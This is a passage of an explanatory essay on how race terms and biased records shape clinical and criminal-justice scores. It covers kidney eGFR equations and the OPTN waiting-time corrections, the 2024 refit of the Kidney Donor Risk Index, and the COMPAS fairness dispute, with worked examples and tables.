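The study also included direct GFR measurements, which help to show whether the coefficient counts as historical policy bias. For people with a measured GFR between 20 and 25, estimates with the coefficient were 5.1 points too high on average. Estimates without it were 1.3 points too high, an error that could be due to chance. Accuracy was therefore not a good reason for the adjustment near the cut-off. But at a measured GFR of 40 to 45, estimates with the coefficient were almost exactly right on average, while those without it were 5.9 points too low. Everyone in the analysis was Black, so the results can't be used to tell whether the equation also overestimated GFR for other patients near the cut-off.

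Leaving race out of an equation does not always make patients eligible earlier. Zelnick and colleagues also tried an existing race-free equation based on cystatin C, another substance the kidneys clear from the blood. It overestimated measured GFR by 5.6 points, more than the creatinine equation with the coefficient did, and patients took about as long to reach 20 with it. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) reports that, among newer equations, the race-free creatinine equation seemed likely to narrow the racial gap in waiting time before dialysis the most, while one that combined creatinine with cystatin C still left a difference.

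### The race-free equation and the returned years

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race in eGFR. The following year it recommended a new CKD-EPI creatinine equation. For the same men as before, this is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The estimate for the 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 is now 19.3, whatever his race. The 2009 equation gave 20.9 if he was Black and 18.0 otherwise. The new estimates fall between the two old ones because the researchers refitted the whole equation without race.

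*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a briefing for OPTN's board, describes the two changes to transplant policy that followed. From July 27, 2022, OPTN prohibited hospitals from using race-inclusive estimates for transplant listing. This didn't restore waiting time that people had already lost, so a second policy took effect on January 5, 2023. It gave hospitals a year to go through their kidney waiting lists, find Black candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the old equations, and request an earlier start date for them. OPTN's board had approved this policy unanimously, according to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit organisation that has run the waiting list for OPTN.

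The correction was feasible partly because laboratories had often printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. A hospital could look for an old report where the result for Black patients was above 20 and the other was 20 or below. The patient's waiting time could then be recounted from the date of that report.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that they analysed 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, 31.1% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total gain of 51,061 years. Half of the gains were between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and the largest was 21.2 years.

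To see whether the corrections led to transplants, the researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a policy begins. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy started (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for all other candidates did not change significantly (interval −1.8 to 0.7). A general change in transplantation is therefore less likely to explain the rise, but something else that affected only Black candidates in early 2023 could still have contributed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of the people with corrected times had received a kidney by the end of the study.

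Transplant rates then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings per month, or about 3 per 1,000 over 30 months. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the curve had flattened because the policy had repaid a historical debt. That could explain why the gain among Black candidates stopped growing, but not the decline, because the rate for everyone else fell at the same pace.

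### Patients without old records

A patient could get time back only if the hospital could find an old laboratory result that qualified. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 candidates whom UNOS had identified for review at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Of these, 109 gained time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 gained none because the hospital couldn't find a qualifying result. The remaining 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

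A missing result does not prove that the coefficient delayed someone. Some people first learn they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail, and may never have had a test result in the relevant range. Others were tested at a clinic or emergency department whose records the transplant hospital couldn't see.

National figures show a similar pattern. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected in the first year, and that the share varied between hospitals. Schold suggests that patients with better access to care probably had more old results to submit. If so, the remedy worked least well for people who had received the least care, and the corrected waiting times still partly reflect who could afford to see a doctor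 ten years earlier.

To make the searches more consistent, OPTN issued a policy notice that has required hospitals, since September 10, 2025, to write down which sources they check, record the results and tell every candidate whether they submitted a request. Hospitals still can't find results for blood tests that no doctor ordered.

The correction also applies only to people who get onto a waiting list. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports that two years after Stanford's hospitals and clinics dropped the coefficient, referrals and visits to kidney specialists had not changed for Black patients. The coefficient may have affected when waiting time began more than whether patients saw a specialist, though results from one health system aren't enough to establish this.

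### Accuracy, drug doses and donors

City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the old adjustment made estimates more accurate across races and that the new equation gives up that accuracy for the sake of equity. It cites a research estimate that the new equation would reclassify more than 10 million non-Black Americans as having milder kidney disease or none, and more than 1 million Black Americans as having more severe disease or disease for the first time. The American Spectator's *Now We're Misdiagnosing Chronic Kidney Disease for Racial Equity*, by a retired biostatistician, argues that the race-free estimate exaggerates how common kidney disease is among Black people.

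The two equations partly support this. In the worked example, the new equation raises a non-Black man's estimate by about 7%. If his old estimate was 19.5, his new one is about 20.8, and he now has to wait longer to qualify. Which estimate is more accurate depends on the patient. The measurements by Zelnick and colleagues support the critics at a GFR of 40 to 45 but go against them at 20 to 25. However, the race-free version in that study was the 2009 equation without the coefficient, and it gives lower results than the 2021 equation.

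City Journal also concludes that ten non-Black patients risk losing access to treatment for every Black patient who gains it. That doesn't follow for transplants, because the 10 million are people whose diagnosis might change, and the vast majority are far from needing a transplant. Khazanchi's group counted only 181,314 active candidates of all races in three and a half years. A missed diagnosis of mild disease can still do harm, for instance if a patient doesn't get drugs that slow the damage.

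The same error can help a patient in one decision and hurt them in another. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so doctors often lower the dose when eGFR is low. If a race-free equation underestimates a Black patient's kidney function, the patient may qualify for a transplant sooner but get too little of a cancer drug. If it overestimates a White patient's function, the dose may be too high. Living donors must have healthy kidneys, so an estimate that is too low could also lead a hospital to turn away a Black volunteer, who may be a relative of a Black patient who needs a transplant.

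Despite these risks, the main professional bodies do not support keeping race in the calculation. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of US pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide move to race-free eGFR in decisions about medication. When a dose or a donation depends on a few points of eGFR, a hospital can measure GFR directly instead of choosing between equations. Mayo Clinic has done this for transplant candidates, but many hospitals lack access to the test or find it too expensive.

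### A remedy that depends on race

Another complaint is that the correction itself treats people differently by race. Hospitals must review candidates registered as Black, including those registered with more than one race, and a candidate registered only as White can't qualify. OPTN answers that race-inclusive calculations hadn't raised other candidates' estimates, so those candidates have no lost time to recover. On this view, the correction uses race only because race was the input that caused the delay. It moves a Black candidate's start date to when the candidate would have qualified under the calculation laboratories already used for everyone else.

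Critics correctly reply that moving one person up in the ranking moves somebody else down. If the number of kidneys had stayed fixed and each group's share of listings matched its share of candidates, a gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 Black listings would have meant that other candidates lost about 2.4 per 1,000. The confidence interval for other candidates excludes a loss that large. But if the gain was 3.5, at the low end of its confidence interval, the matching loss would be about 1.6, which the interval for other candidates doesn't exclude. Supporters of the policy could accept a loss of that size and argue that those candidates had been ahead only because of the coefficient.

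The federal government has since become stricter about the use of race in IOTA, a related programme that aims to increase access to kidney transplants. The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet, quotes a rule for the programme under which allocation and transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The rule took effect on July 1, 2026. It does not cover the waiting-time corrections, which Schold described as still in place that June.

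### The lawsuits

Some patients want compensation as well as waiting time. Anthony Randall, a Black kidney candidate at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, sued the hospital and UNOS on behalf of a proposed class of patients. According to Midpage's case summary (2024), he alleges that UNOS permitted and encouraged the race adjustment for years, although evidence against it had emerged by 2011. At least ten people have sued UNOS since 2023, according to Word In Black (2026).

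In the case against UNOS and Cedars-Sinai, the court has not yet decided whether either is liable. In February 2026 Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong heard the request to certify a class, which would let the suit cover thousands of patients, and deferred a ruling. Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026) reports that the judge also denied joint motions by the two defendants. Caulder's *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (2026) reports that, the same month, a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's separate discrimination suit against UNOS to proceed.

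UNOS argues that it did not choose the equation. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS asked to be dropped from a proposed class action because its policy was "silent" about how hospitals calculated the scores. The argument has some merit. A cut-off of 20 treats everyone alike if the estimates are equally accurate, and a multiplier on a laboratory report affects allocation only when someone applies a cut-off to the result. Using the two together caused the delay, and the courts have to decide who should have noticed the problem.

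Other medical estimates have also included race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. In transplantation, the index that rates the quality of donated kidneys also had a race term, which researchers had fitted to records of how long past transplants lasted.

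## The race term in the kidney donor risk index

The Kidney Donor Risk Index (KDRI) estimates how quickly a deceased donor's kidney will fail compared with one from a reference donor. OPTN began using it to allocate kidneys in 2014, and until October 2024 the formula assigned a higher risk to kidneys from Black donors. Unlike the eGFR equations, the KDRI is based on transplant outcomes. Those outcomes depend on the donor's genes and health, but also on the care recipients get after the operation, so past policy could have affected them.

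### From donor to percentile

The KDRI comes from a Cox proportional hazards model, a common method for studying how long things last. The hazard is the rate at which kidneys that still work at a given moment fail. In this model each donor characteristic multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, which is the same one year after the transplant as ten years after it. According to OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index* (2021), the developers used outcomes from nearly 70,000 adults who received a first kidney from a deceased donor between 1995 and 2005. Their reference donor was a 40-year-old who was not Black and had no diabetes, high blood pressure or hepatitis C. For any other donor:

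KDRI = e^(sum of the donor's coefficients)

Adding coefficients in the exponent is the same as multiplying risks. For a 50-year-old donor with high blood pressure who otherwise matches the reference donor, each of the ten years over age 40 adds 0.0128 and high blood pressure adds 0.126. The KDRI is therefore e^(0.128 + 0.126), or 1.14 × 1.13, which is 1.29. The model predicts that at any time after the transplant, this kidney will fail at a rate 29% above that of a kidney from the reference donor.

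OPTN then converts the KDRI to the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a percentile among all donors from whom surgeons recovered a kidney in the previous calendar year. A higher KDPI is worse. The median KDRI in 2019 was 1.29, so the kidney in the example would have a KDPI of 50%. Because the KDPI is a ranking, a new formula that lowers it for some donors must raise it for others.

The order in which candidates are offered a kidney depends on its KDPI band. There are four, from best to worst: 0–20%, 21–34%, 35–85% and 86–100%. Kidneys in the best band go first to the candidates with the longest expected survival after a transplant, as estimated by a separate score. Children have high priority for kidneys up to 34%. A hospital needs a patient's written consent before the patient can receive offers of kidneys above 85%. *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Poff,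 2024), a briefing for OPTN's board, reported that 71.2% of kidneys recovered in the worst band between March 2021 and March 2023 were not transplanted, compared with 26% of all recovered kidneys.

These bands rely heavily on a rather weak predictor. When one of two transplanted kidneys fails before the other, the KDPI will have ranked it as the riskier one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OPTN warned against treating all kidneys on one side of a cut-off as good and all those on the other as bad, although its allocation policy applies different rules on each side.

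### Two kidneys that differ only in the donor's race

The original coefficient for Black donors was 0.179, which multiplied the KDRI by e^0.179, or 1.196. If the 50-year-old donor in the example were Black, the KDRI would rise from 1.29 to 1.54 and the KDPI from 50% to about 68%. For donors between 18 and 50, being Black raised the KDRI as much as being 14 years older.

The race term changes a kidney's predicted survival much less than its rank. Among the 2019 donors, a kidney at the 20% mark had a KDRI of 0.96. Multiplying by 1.196 gives 1.15, just short of the 40% mark. OPTN put five-year graft survival at 79.9% for kidneys at the 20% mark and 76.8% for those at 40%. The race term could therefore move a kidney almost 20 percentile points, and out of the best band, for a survival difference of about three percentage points. In another example, from Poff, race alone raises a kidney's KDPI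 by 13 points and puts it in the worst band.

Because the donor has died, any harm from the score falls on patients on the waiting list. A Black donor's kidney is more likely to be a good tissue match for a Black candidate, and Black candidates make up about 30% of the national list. If high scores lead hospitals to turn down kidneys from Black donors, Black patients probably lose more than their share of transplants.

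### Why Black donors' kidneys failed sooner

A coefficient in a hazard model measures an association but doesn't explain it. Genes are one possible cause of the association. The protein made by the APOL1 gene kills some of the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and two variants of the gene protect against a strain that resists the ordinary protein. But people who inherit one of these variants from each parent are more likely to develop kidney disease. In *The APOL1 gene and kidney transplantation*, Tavares, Requião-Moura and colleagues (2026) reported that 13% of African Americans have two risk variants. They concluded that kidneys from donors with two risk variants fail sooner, and that kidneys from Black donors without risk variants last about as long as anyone else's.

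If that is right, the race term overstated the risk for nearly nine in ten Black donors and understated it for the rest. APOL1 may not account for the whole term, however. *The application of genetic testing technology in kidney transplantation*, a 2026 review, reports that the risk of late failure nearly doubles when the donor has two copies of a risk variant. If two risk variants double the hazard and 13% of Black donors have them, the average hazard for Black donors rises by about 13%, or two-thirds of the 19.6% in the original formula. To produce the full 19.6%, two variants would have to multiply the hazard by about 2.5. This is a rough check, since the share of donors with two variants may differ from the share in the population.

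Attempts to replace race with APOL1 status have had mixed results. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Julian's group of 1,149 Black deceased donors. When the model included APOL1 genotype, race no longer had a significant effect, and about 85% of the Black donors' kidneys moved to a less hazardous category, close to the 87% expected if only donors with two risk variants kept a penalty. The new model predicted graft survival about as well as the old one. Some later analyses agreed, but Gill's group did not find a uniform relationship between the genotype and survival after transplant.

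Recent laboratory work suggests how the variants could do harm. *APOL1-Risk Genotype Induces Inflammatory and Hypoxic Gene Expression in Donor Kidneys* reported a large rise in APOL1 activity in a high-risk kidney while a machine pumped warm fluid through it. The experiment used kidneys that hospitals had declined to transplant, so it could not show what happens in a recipient. The strongest evidence should come from APOLLO, a US study that began enrolling in 2019 and is designed to test whether donor genotype should replace race in the KDRI. In February 2026, Tavares and colleagues described it as still under way.

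Another possible cause is donor health that the formula doesn't capture. In *Employment status at transplant influences ethnic disparities in outcomes after deceased donor kidney transplantation*, an analysis of 47,182 transplants, African American donors were younger than European American donors (median age 35, compared with 41), but a larger share had high blood pressure (26.8%, compared with 20.3%). The KDRI adds the same amount for high blood pressure whether a donor took medication for it or went untreated for 15 years. If Black donors' blood pressure was more often untreated, their kidneys would have more damage than the formula accounts for, and the race term would capture the difference. The formula also omits biopsy results, which might reveal such damage.

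The cause may also lie with recipients. Black donors' kidneys go disproportionately to Black patients, who may have had more trouble paying for drugs or getting follow-up care. The analysis of 47,182 transplants linked recipients' employment status to ethnic disparities in outcomes. Models with a race term usually try to adjust for differences between recipients. *Updating the kidney donor risk index* (Miller, Poff and colleagues, 2025) lists recipients' age, diagnosis, years on dialysis and race among the characteristics in its model, but not income, employment or insurance. The model compares recipients within the same transplant centre, so differences between hospitals are a less likely explanation than differences in what happens to patients after they go home.

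Whether the race term reflects historical policy bias depends on which of these causes explains it. The effect of APOL1 variants wouldn't count, because equal treatment would not remove it. Worse aftercare given to Black recipients for no medical reason would count. It would also make the KDRI misleading, because a score meant to describe the kidney would partly describe how the health system treated the recipient. Donor health is a harder case. If doctors had undertreated Black donors' blood pressure, past decisions would have caused the damage, but the damage would be real and no allocation rule could repair the kidney, much as with the invented patient whose doctor has already referred them too late.

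Hepatitis C shows how a change in treatment can make a coefficient obsolete. The original formula added 0.24 for donors with the virus, which multiplied the hazard by 1.27. That was a reasonable estimate when the drugs worked badly. From 2014, new antivirals cured more than 95% of patients, and surgeons began to give infected kidneys to uninfected people and treat them afterwards. When Miller and colleagues refitted the original model to transplants from 2018 to 2021, the hepatitis C coefficient was −0.04 and no longer significant. The coefficient for Black donors fell only from 0.18 to 0.15. We can't tell from this which explanation is right, since the effects of genes and of unequal care could both have persisted.

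### The 2024 revision

OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee considered three ways to remove the race term: setting the race and hepatitis C coefficients to zero while leaving the rest of the formula unchanged, refitting the whole model without them, or replacing race with APOL1. The committee judged that the evidence on APOL1 was insufficient and that too few hospitals had access to the test. It chose to refit the model, partly because refitting lets the other coefficients adjust. The new formula took effect on October 31, 2024, according to *Race and Hepatitis C Status No Longer Included in Calculation*, a notice from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN.

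Miller and colleagues fitted the new formula, which has eight donor factors instead of ten, to 50,769 transplants from 2018 to 2021. The coefficient for diabetes rose from 0.130 in the original to 0.258, mostly because the newer data differ from the old. Within the newer data, removing race and hepatitis C changed every remaining donor coefficient by less than 10%, so little of the effect previously assigned to race shifted to the other factors.

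The new formula leaves out information that a patient deciding whether to accept a kidney might want. Even in the newer data, Black donors' kidneys failed at a rate about 16% higher than those of other donors with the same recorded characteristics. However, Miller and colleagues found that the model ranked kidneys about as well without the two factors, and that its calibration didn't change substantially in any group of donors or recipients they examined. Dale and colleagues describe an earlier test on 66,987 transplants in which the measure of ranking accuracy was 0.640 with race and 0.639 without it. A coefficient can reflect a real average difference and still add little to a model, especially when it applies to about 13% of donors and gives them all the same penalty.

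Some commenters also objected that dropping hepatitis C would move infected kidneys into the bands where children have priority and uninfected kidneys out of them. Parents rarely accept infected kidneys for a child, and the antivirals are approved only from the age of three. Poff reported that, under the new model, about 11% of donors in the two best bands would have a positive hepatitis C test. The committee decided that the risk was small and promised to monitor it.

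The committee expected the revision to move kidneys between bands but not to save many from disposal. Hospitals left more than 19,000 recovered kidneys unused between 2018 and 2021. Miller and colleagues estimated that removing the two factors would have left about 39 fewer kidneys from Black donors unused in those years, and 46 more from other donors.

### The first year

In the official six-month report, *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*, Booker (2025) found that the median KDPI fell from 69% to 58% for Black donors and rose from 57% to 64% for White donors. Booker also scored the same donors with both formulas, which rules out a change in the donors as the explanation. The new formula put 34.4% of Black donors in a better KDPI band than the old one would have.

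The fullest account comes from He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, who compared the year before the change with the year after it. The Black-donor share of kidneys in the best band rose from 6.9% to 16.9%, and in the worst band it fell from 22.9% to 12.4%. They also calculated how many of the recovered kidneys surgeons transplanted:

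| KDPI band | Black donors, before | Black donors, after | Other donors, before | Other donors, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 21–34% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| 35–85% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 86–100% | 37.0% | 34.4% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| All bands | 66.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

Use of kidneys from Black donors fell in every band, although the declines in the 21–34% and 86–100% bands could be due to chance. Yet overall use rose by 4.6 percentage points. This can happen because the overall rate also depends on how many kidneys are in each band, and many left the band where use is lowest. The share of Black donors' kidneys in that worst band fell from 36% before the change to 20% afterwards. If surgeons had kept using kidneys in each band at the old rates, the new mix would have raised overall use from 66.9% to 75.9%.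 Lower rates within the bands reduced that gain by 4.4 points.

The share of kidneys used can fall in every band even if no surgeon changes a decision. Suppose the middle and worst bands each have 100 kidneys. Surgeons use 80 in the middle band and 36 in the worst, where they use 12 of the 20 best kidneys and 24 of the other 80. A new formula then moves those 20 best kidneys into the middle band. Use in the middle band falls from 80% to 77%, because the added kidneys are worse than the average kidney there. Use in the worst band falls from 36% to 30%, because it has lost its best kidneys. Surgeons still use 116 of the 200. If they now accept 14 of the 20 that moved instead of 12, the total rises to 118, but the rates in both bands are still lower than before.

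The figures for other donors fit this account. Some of their kidneys moved into worse bands, and their rates rose in all four bands.

The example also shows that moving kidneys between bands cannot by itself raise the total. Either surgeons accepted kidneys they would earlier have refused, or the recovered kidneys were easier to place. The second possibility matters because transplants from Black donors fell from 2,838 to 2,765, and the rate rose because surgeons recovered 372 fewer of these kidneys. If they had stopped recovering some of the least promising ones, the rate would have risen without helping any patient.

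He and colleagues suggest that transplant centres may have kept judging Black donors' kidneys by past experience or entrenched beliefs after the score changed. Surgeons in the second year used Black donors' kidneys less often than other donors' kidneys in three of the four bands, which supports this suggestion. He and colleagues also write that a coefficient of 0.15 for Black donors remained in the updated model. But the current formula in OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index* (2024) has no race term. The 0.15 comes from the step before Miller's group removed race.

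Alternatively, the kidneys that changed bands may differ from others in their new band in ways that surgeons can see. A kidney whose KDPI falls from 90% to 80% is still near the worse end of the 35–85% band, so we would expect it to have a below-average chance of use. Surgeons also look at biopsies and medical histories that the score leaves out. Before the change, they used Black donors' kidneys more often than others in every band, which suggests that they were already partly discounting the race penalty.

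Oki, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Early evaluation of temporal trends in discard of deceased donor kidneys*, provide some evidence against a persistent racial penalty. They analysed 32,547 kidneys from April 2024 to April 2025. After adjusting for other risk factors, they found no association between a donor being Black and discard, either before or after the revision. Their results come from a conference abstract and cover only six months under the new formula, so they could have missed a modest penalty. Still, differences between the kidneys seem to explain more of the pattern than surgeons' attachment to the old score. Records of individual offers, which He and colleagues did not have, would help to settle this by showing whether surgeons turned down a Black donor's kidney and then accepted a similar one from a donor who was not Black.

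Other rules changed during the same period. Organ procurement organisations had increasingly been skipping people on the list to place kidneys faster, and in August 2025 HRSA and OPTN acted to restrain this. The share of transplanted kidneys allocated out of sequence fell from 20.2% to 16.8% between the two years. Kidney use also rose for donors who weren't Black, even though their scores had worsened on average, so something besides the new formula probably contributed to the increase.

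### Does a high score itself lead to discard?

The high discard rate for kidneys scored above 85% is weak evidence that the score influences surgeons, because many of those kidneys are in poor condition and surgeons would refuse them anyway. A better test compares similar kidneys on opposite sides of the 85% cutoff. A kidney at 86% has almost the same estimated risk as one at 85%, but it needs written consent and goes to candidates in a different order. OPTN also updates the comparison group every year, so kidneys with the same KDRI can fall on different sides of the cutoff in different years.

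He and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Crannell's group, which reported that hospitals discard kidneys more often when the kidneys are labelled high-KDPI. Miller and colleagues treat this labelling effect as demonstrated, although the title of one of the two papers they cite calls it "alleged". Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Fixing a Mismatch* (2025) that reliance on the KDPI has led to the discard of usable kidneys. Half of transplanted kidneys with a KDPI above 85% last at least 5.6 years, which may matter a great deal to a 75-year-old on dialysis.

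An older label provides contrary evidence. Before the KDPI, hospitals called a kidney "expanded criteria" if the donor was at least 60, or was 50 to 59 with two of three risk factors. *Deceased Donor Characteristics and Kidney Transplant Outcomes* reports that kidneys with this label were no more likely to be discarded than others in the same KDRI range, which suggests surgeons were responding to the kidney's condition rather than to the label. This doesn't rule out an effect of the KDPI, which comes with a precise number and a consent form.

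The 2024 revision offers a test of whether the score affects kidney use, because it changed the scores of Black donors' kidneys but not the kidneys themselves. The share of kidneys used rose by 4.6 percentage points for Black donors and 2.0 for others. The difference is about 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.7, calculated from the counts that He and colleagues published. The true uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats two kidneys from the same donor as independent. Oki and colleagues found no significant change in the discard of Black donors' kidneys over the first six months. If the score does affect discard, surgeons' beliefs about the kidney may not be the only reason. A lower KDPI can also change who gets the first offer and remove the need for written consent, so a kidney could be accepted sooner even if every surgeon ignored the score.

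## Criminal risk scores and the records they learn from

US courts use risk scores to help decide bail, sentences and parole. These scores usually use arrests as a proxy for crime, much as the health algorithm used spending as a proxy for illness. Arrests depend on what the police do as well as what the person does. Courts also provide some of the best evidence on whether seeing a prediction changes officials' decisions.

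### What the scores predict

The best-known tool is COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software scores their risk of recidivism (a return to crime), violent recidivism and failure to appear in court from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that Northpointe's user guide describes the recidivism score as predicting "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". When Northpointe tested the score in 2009, it measured recidivism by arrests that led to a charge.

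Judges in dozens of counties use a simpler tool before trial, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe its three outputs in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*: a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent activity. The PSA uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A court can check who missed a hearing, although the number may depend on its own policies, such as whether it sends reminders. New criminal activity usually means a new arrest. Defendants who stay in jail can't miss a hearing or commit a crime outside, so the labels are informative only for those who were released, a selection problem that also affects transplant data.

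Past decisions also affect the information that goes into a score. From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky scored defendants on twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a case already pending added the most points, 7, and earlier misdemeanour convictions added 2. McKay also notes that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. A judge who sets bail that a defendant can't pay therefore makes a conviction more likely, and that conviction can raise the person's score after a later arrest.

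### Two districts with the same rate of reoffending

Suppose that courts in each of two districts release 1,000 people, and 200 of them (20%) commit another offence within two years. In the first district an offence leads to an arrest 25% of the time. In the second, which has more police patrols, it does so 50% of the time. If each of these people commits one offence and the police arrest nobody by mistake, the recorded re-arrest rates are:

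First district: 0.20 × 25% = 5%

Second district: 0.20 × 50% = 10%

A score that uses the district, or something closely related to it, will predict 5% for people in the first district and 10% for people in the second. Both predictions are calibrated, but people in the second district look twice as risky even though they are equally likely to offend. A judge who released only people with a predicted risk below 8% would release everyone from the first district and nobody from the second.

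A policy-conditional prediction would depend on how the police plan to patrol. If an offence led to arrest 37.5% of the time in both districts, the re-arrest rate would be 7.5% in each. But suppose the city treats the scores as a measure of crime and moves patrols to the second district. The chance of arrest falls to 15% in the first district and rises to 60% in the second. The recorded re-arrest rates become 3% and 12%, so the second district looks four times as risky even though the number of people who offend hasn't changed.

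If the second district got its extra patrols for a good reason, such as a series of burglaries, this isn't historical policy bias. But the score still misleads anyone who reads it as the chance of offending.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes about Black and White defendants. Its reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to Broward County court records and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. Their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants give these rates:

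| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with recorded recidivism | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored higher risk, among those without recorded recidivism (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share scored low risk, among those with recorded recidivism (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share with recorded recidivism, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score had about the same rate of recidivism whatever their race. The last row of the table broadly supports Northpointe's claim.

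*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters built the two-year dataset. The error inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The first and last rows of the table are therefore too high, but the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it doesn't settle the dispute.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a score generally can't be calibrated within each of two groups and also have the same average in both groups, among people who have the recorded outcome and among those who don't. A score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group has the outcome.

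A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. If the score is calibrated, the average for the whole group equals p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

When prediction is imperfect, this can be rearranged as:

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same for both groups, the left side is the same too, so p must also be the same. With perfect prediction, x is 0 and y is 1, and the first equation holds for any base rate.

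Chouldechova reached a similar result for recidivism scores in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Suppose that in both groups 60% of the people scored higher risk are arrested again, and 60% of the people arrested again had been scored higher risk. With the recorded base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, the false positive rates would be 42% and 26%. Much of the gap ProPublica found would therefore appear even with a tool that did equally well on these two measures in both groups. The gap can still harm people who would not have reoffended. Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not recommending a way to resolve the conflict.

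### Why both standards miss bias in the records

Both sides in the dispute checked the scores against recorded recidivism. If the records are biased, neither check will reveal it.

In the two districts above, the true rate of reoffending is 20%, so a score of 20% for everyone would satisfy all of Kleinberg's conditions if an auditor could check it against offences. But the recorded base rates are 5% and 10%, and no imperfect score can satisfy all the conditions when it is checked against those records. An auditor who relies on the records could therefore mistake an effect of the difference in policing for an unavoidable trade-off between the standards.

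A score can also pass every check and be badly wrong. Suppose that 40% of people in the first district reoffend instead of 20%, while the chances of arrest stay at 25% and 50%. The recorded rate is then 10% in both districts. A score of 10% for everyone is calibrated and has the same average in both, although people in the first district are twice as likely to reoffend.

The audit can also count correct predictions as errors. In the original example, 950 people in the first district have no new arrest, but 150 of them did reoffend. If the tool had given one of those 150 a high score, the audit would count it as a false positive.

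*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that critics who say fairness constraints make predictions less accurate usually measure accuracy against re-arrest. A constraint that worsens predictions of arrest might improve predictions of crime. This is a good reason to doubt the supposed loss of accuracy, although it doesn't show that a particular constraint would help. The article's claim that models such as COMPAS amplify bias from their training data is weaker. What it calls the "training dataset" is ProPublica's sample of people whom COMPAS had already scored, which can't show what was in the records Northpointe used to build the tool.

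### Are arrests for violence a better measure?

Developers could respond by predicting only arrests for violent crime. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) set out the case for this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. Police have much less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports also roughly matches that of people arrested. Several studies of crimes known to the police found that police arrested Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones. By contrast, there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences.

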